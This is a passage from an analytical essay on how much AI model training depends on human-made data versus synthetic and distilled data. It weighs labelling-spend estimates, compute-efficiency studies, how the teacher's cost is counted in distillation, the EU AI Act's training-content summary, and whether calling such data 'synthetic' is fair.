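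Mechanize, which sells such tasks, concludes that developers should spend heavily on good ones because a bad task wastes the computing used to train on it. The principle is reasonable, but its estimate of the computing cost is high. Mechanize attributes the group of 64 attempts to DeepSeek-R1's training, whereas DeepSeek's paper describes 16 attempts per question for R1-Zero. With 16 attempts, the computing cost over five runs falls to $600. A laboratory that runs its own models may also pay less than $15 per million tokens.

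Chinese laboratories as a group also pay people for training data, whatever some of them gain from other models' answers. In September 2026, American agencies called distillation the core of several Chinese companies' development strategy. Two months later, Forbes estimated that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*.

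Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, estimate that the main data-labelling companies' combined 2024 revenues were 3.1 times the computing cost of training six leading models. The two figures aren't closely comparable, because the revenues came from all of the companies' customers and projects, while the computing costs cover only each model's final training run and leave out experiments and earlier research.

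Zhu and Kang also report that labelling costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, and attribute this largely to Mercor's growth from $1 million to $100 million in annual recurring revenue. But Scale alone had sales of about $870 million, so an extra $99 million could not have multiplied the market's total by 88. The figure looks more like an average of the companies' growth rates.

Their two case studies estimate what human data would have cost:

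| Model | Computing cost | Training examples | Assumed cost of human-made data | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M1 | $500,000 | About 140,000 | $14 million | 28 |
| SkyRL-SQL | $360 | 600 | $60,000 | 167 |

Both estimates assume that each example would cost $100 if a person made it. MiniMax did not publish its labelling costs, so the $14 million isn't evidence that it spent anything near that amount. If the company took its examples from existing collections or had a model write them, the table shows how much human labour it avoided paying for. Even if their ratios are wrong, Zhu and Kang are right that organisations tracking computing and other inputs to AI should also track spending on human data.

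Some evidence suggests that developers expect to need less human data. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* covers a forecast that OpenAI's yearly spending on acquiring training data will fall from $500 million to $200 million. This may refer mainly to licences for existing text, in which case the fall suggests that OpenAI will license less text but is little guide to its demand for experts. If the forecast includes all human data, it is hard to reconcile with the billions that Epoch AI describes. It is also weaker evidence than actual spending would be.

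Leading developers still pay a lot for new human work, especially for professional tasks, but their spending does not show how much worse their models would be without it. A developer may pay for experts because they are indispensable, or because a small improvement in a legal or medical product is worth far more than their fees.

### How much progress do studies credit to data?

If human data were becoming less important, one might expect recent progress to come mainly from more computing and better algorithms. Researchers usually describe such progress as a gain in compute efficiency. For example, a method that reaches the same result with one-twelfth of the computing is a 12-fold gain. Until recently, most studies used "algorithmic progress" for all improvement that more computing could not explain, so the term covered better data as well as better algorithms.

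An experiment from September 2026 separated the effects of model design and training data. The researchers chose a published model design and a public dataset for each stage between 2019 and 2025, then trained small models on different combinations of the two. The designs ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The earliest dataset was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, and the latest was Ultra-FineWeb, a much larger and more carefully filtered web collection. The researchers tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

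Better data produced a 12-fold gain in efficiency, and better model design a 3.7-fold gain. Multiplying these would give a 44-fold gain, but when the researchers tested the newest design and dataset together against the oldest pair, they found a gain of about 15-fold over six years, or 1.57-fold a year. The separate gains therefore can't be multiplied, but they still suggest that data contributed more than model design in this setting.

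Most of the datasets in the comparison were different selections from the same Common Crawl archive, so the 12-fold gain comes largely from finding and filtering web pages better. The gain is evidence of how much developers can get out of existing text, most of it written by people. The comparison did not include synthetic data or material that experts had written for training, so it can't be used to estimate what synthetic data has added since.

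The models were also very small by current standards. A small model can't absorb much, so careful data selection matters more than it would for a large one. Much of the work on model design has gone into making large training runs possible, and an experiment with small models can't measure that benefit.

In a personal view published in Epoch AI's newsletter, one writer guesses that progress in AI software, meaning algorithms and data together, cuts the computing needed to reach a given level of ability about tenfold each year. He gives an 80% chance that the rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. At a tenfold rate, DeepSeek-V3 would have been about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. The two designs do not seem different enough to explain such a gap.

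The newsletter credits Beren Millidge with the best argument that data fills most of it. Developers have moved from barely filtered web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text, aimed at the tasks they want a model to do well. They have also spent heavily on data from labelling companies. Alibaba's Qwen3, for example, is much stronger than Meta's Llama 2. Their architectures are very similar, but Qwen3's training data contained far more mathematics, code and test-like questions. The argument rests mostly on experience in the field and on examples like this one, since nobody outside the companies can retrain Llama 2 on Qwen3's data.

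Millidge's argument counts both generated exercises and work by paid experts as data. Progress from "better data" may therefore involve more human work or less, and an estimate of data's total contribution does not show which.

Epoch AI's author finds the point about synthetic data and distillation the most convincing part of the argument. His example is DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97% of its teacher's ability and needed only 3% of the computing used to train the teacher. That looks like a 33-fold gain in efficiency. But such counts usually leave out the teacher, as he points out. If training the teacher took 100 units and training the student took 3, the pair took 103:

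| What one counts | Computing per student | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|
| The student alone | 3 | 33-fold |
| The teacher, shared among 10 students | 13 | 7.7-fold |
| The teacher and a single student | 103 | None |

Leaving out the teacher's training data also lowers the direct human share. A student that learns only from a teacher's text appears to need no human data because the human data went into training the teacher. Counting all of the teacher's human data for every student would overstate the dependence, since many students can share one teacher. Distillation can reproduce existing abilities at a lower cost, but the strongest model of its time has no stronger teacher to learn from.

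The author is not convinced that data explains all of the progress. Some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress. Another explanation is that certain inventions help more as models grow. In one set of experiments, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at a small computing budget and 26 times as efficient at a budget 30 times larger. He thinks both explanations matter but doubts that either fully accounts for the numbers.

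### What European disclosure rules require

Companies could publish the figures that outsiders lack, and the EU's AI Act already requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form of the summary. The duty began in August 2025, but providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before then. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, enforcement starts in August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

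The form has a section on synthetic data, which covers training on another model's outputs, including distillation and AI feedback. Together with other sections, it requires the following:

| Subject | What the provider has to disclose |
|---|---|
| Synthetic data made by or for the provider | Whether it used any, and whether this was text, images or something else |
| Generating models on the market | Their names, with links to their own summaries where these exist |
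| Other generating models, including its own unreleased ones | Information about them, with a general description of their training data if known and if rights holders need it |
| Labels and feedback commissioned from people | A description in words |
| Total amount of text | Under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion |

The names and links help readers trace where a model's training data came from. If a student's summary names its teacher and the teacher has a summary too, a reader can go back one generation and see, for instance, which large public datasets the teacher used. Tracing is likely to fail where the words "if known" apply, because a developer that downloads another company's model often cannot find out what went into it.

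But nobody can calculate the direct human share from the summaries. The European Commission says that providers need not disclose the exact mix of sources, and the ranges for text cover all sources together. Two companies could each train a model on 12 trillion tokens, with 1 billion generated tokens in one training set and 11 trillion in the other. People could have written up to 99.99% of the first set but at most about 8% of the second. If both companies used the same generating model, their entries on synthetic data could be identical.

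It is also uncertain whether the section covers rephrased web pages. The section excludes the use of AI to "clean or enrich data", and gives the example of adding descriptions to images. A page that a model has rewritten as a tutorial is plainly a model's output, so the section should cover it. But Nvidia used rephrasing to improve low-quality pages, which a provider could describe as cleaning. Since rewritten pages make up most of the synthetic text in recent pretraining, a narrow reading could leave out trillions of tokens.

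A crawler may also collect model-written text from the web. The provider did not create this text and may be unable to identify it, so it would appear under web data, along with the human-written pages around it.

The Commission designed the form mainly to help copyright holders and others exercise their rights, and had to balance this against protecting trade secrets. It also hoped to show when companies train models on other models' outputs, partly for competition reasons. It did not aim to measure dependence on human work. Reporting one range for the generated share of tokens and another for the number of commissioned human examples would partly measure that dependence without revealing individual documents. Replacement value would still be unknown, because measuring it requires experiments that providers may never have run.

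### When is the label fair?

The label "synthetic" is misleading about where a model's knowledge came from. It leaves out the people who wrote the documents that a pipeline rewrites, as well as those whose writing trained the teacher. A publisher that wants to know whether a company used its articles learns little from being told the training data was synthetic, because a model may have rewritten those articles sentence by sentence.

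The label can also mislead people who plan or regulate AI development. Suppose a government wants to know how easily a new company could build a model without large collections of human text. It might conclude from a student model trained entirely on generated data that this would be easy. But the company would still need a teacher model trained, directly or indirectly, on such a collection. If suppliers withdrew suitable teachers, the company would lose its supposed independence.

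The best defence of the label is that it describes how developers obtained the text. People call nylon synthetic although it comes from petroleum, and the name does not mislead anyone who knows how nylon is made. Developers likewise learn from the word "synthetic" that a model wrote the data, which helps them assess its likely errors, lack of variety and price.

The label is also fair as a description of how little new human writing is needed to produce one more token. Once a company has a teacher model and a collection of web pages, it can generate another billion tokens by paying for computing. For a manager deciding what to buy next month, this matters more than where the teacher's vocabulary came from. Calling such data "human-derived" would be accurate but would hide that its producer can expand the supply without hiring anyone.

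This defence holds better for the number of tokens than for improvements in the model. A developer can keep rewriting the same pages, but each new version improves the model less. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, text generated from a fixed collection produced only about half the accuracy gain that more human text would have. Where answers can be checked reliably, as in mathematics, generated attempts can improve a model further without new human solutions. For legal advice or financial modelling, developers still pay people to say what a good answer looks like.

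A description of the process would serve both purposes better than the word "synthetic." For example, the data could be described as "eight trillion tokens that a named model rewrote from web pages, plus 20,000 answers graded by lawyers." A publisher could then see that the text had human sources, and a developer could see that a model can produce more of it. The description also shows which part of the work the developer still had to buy from people.
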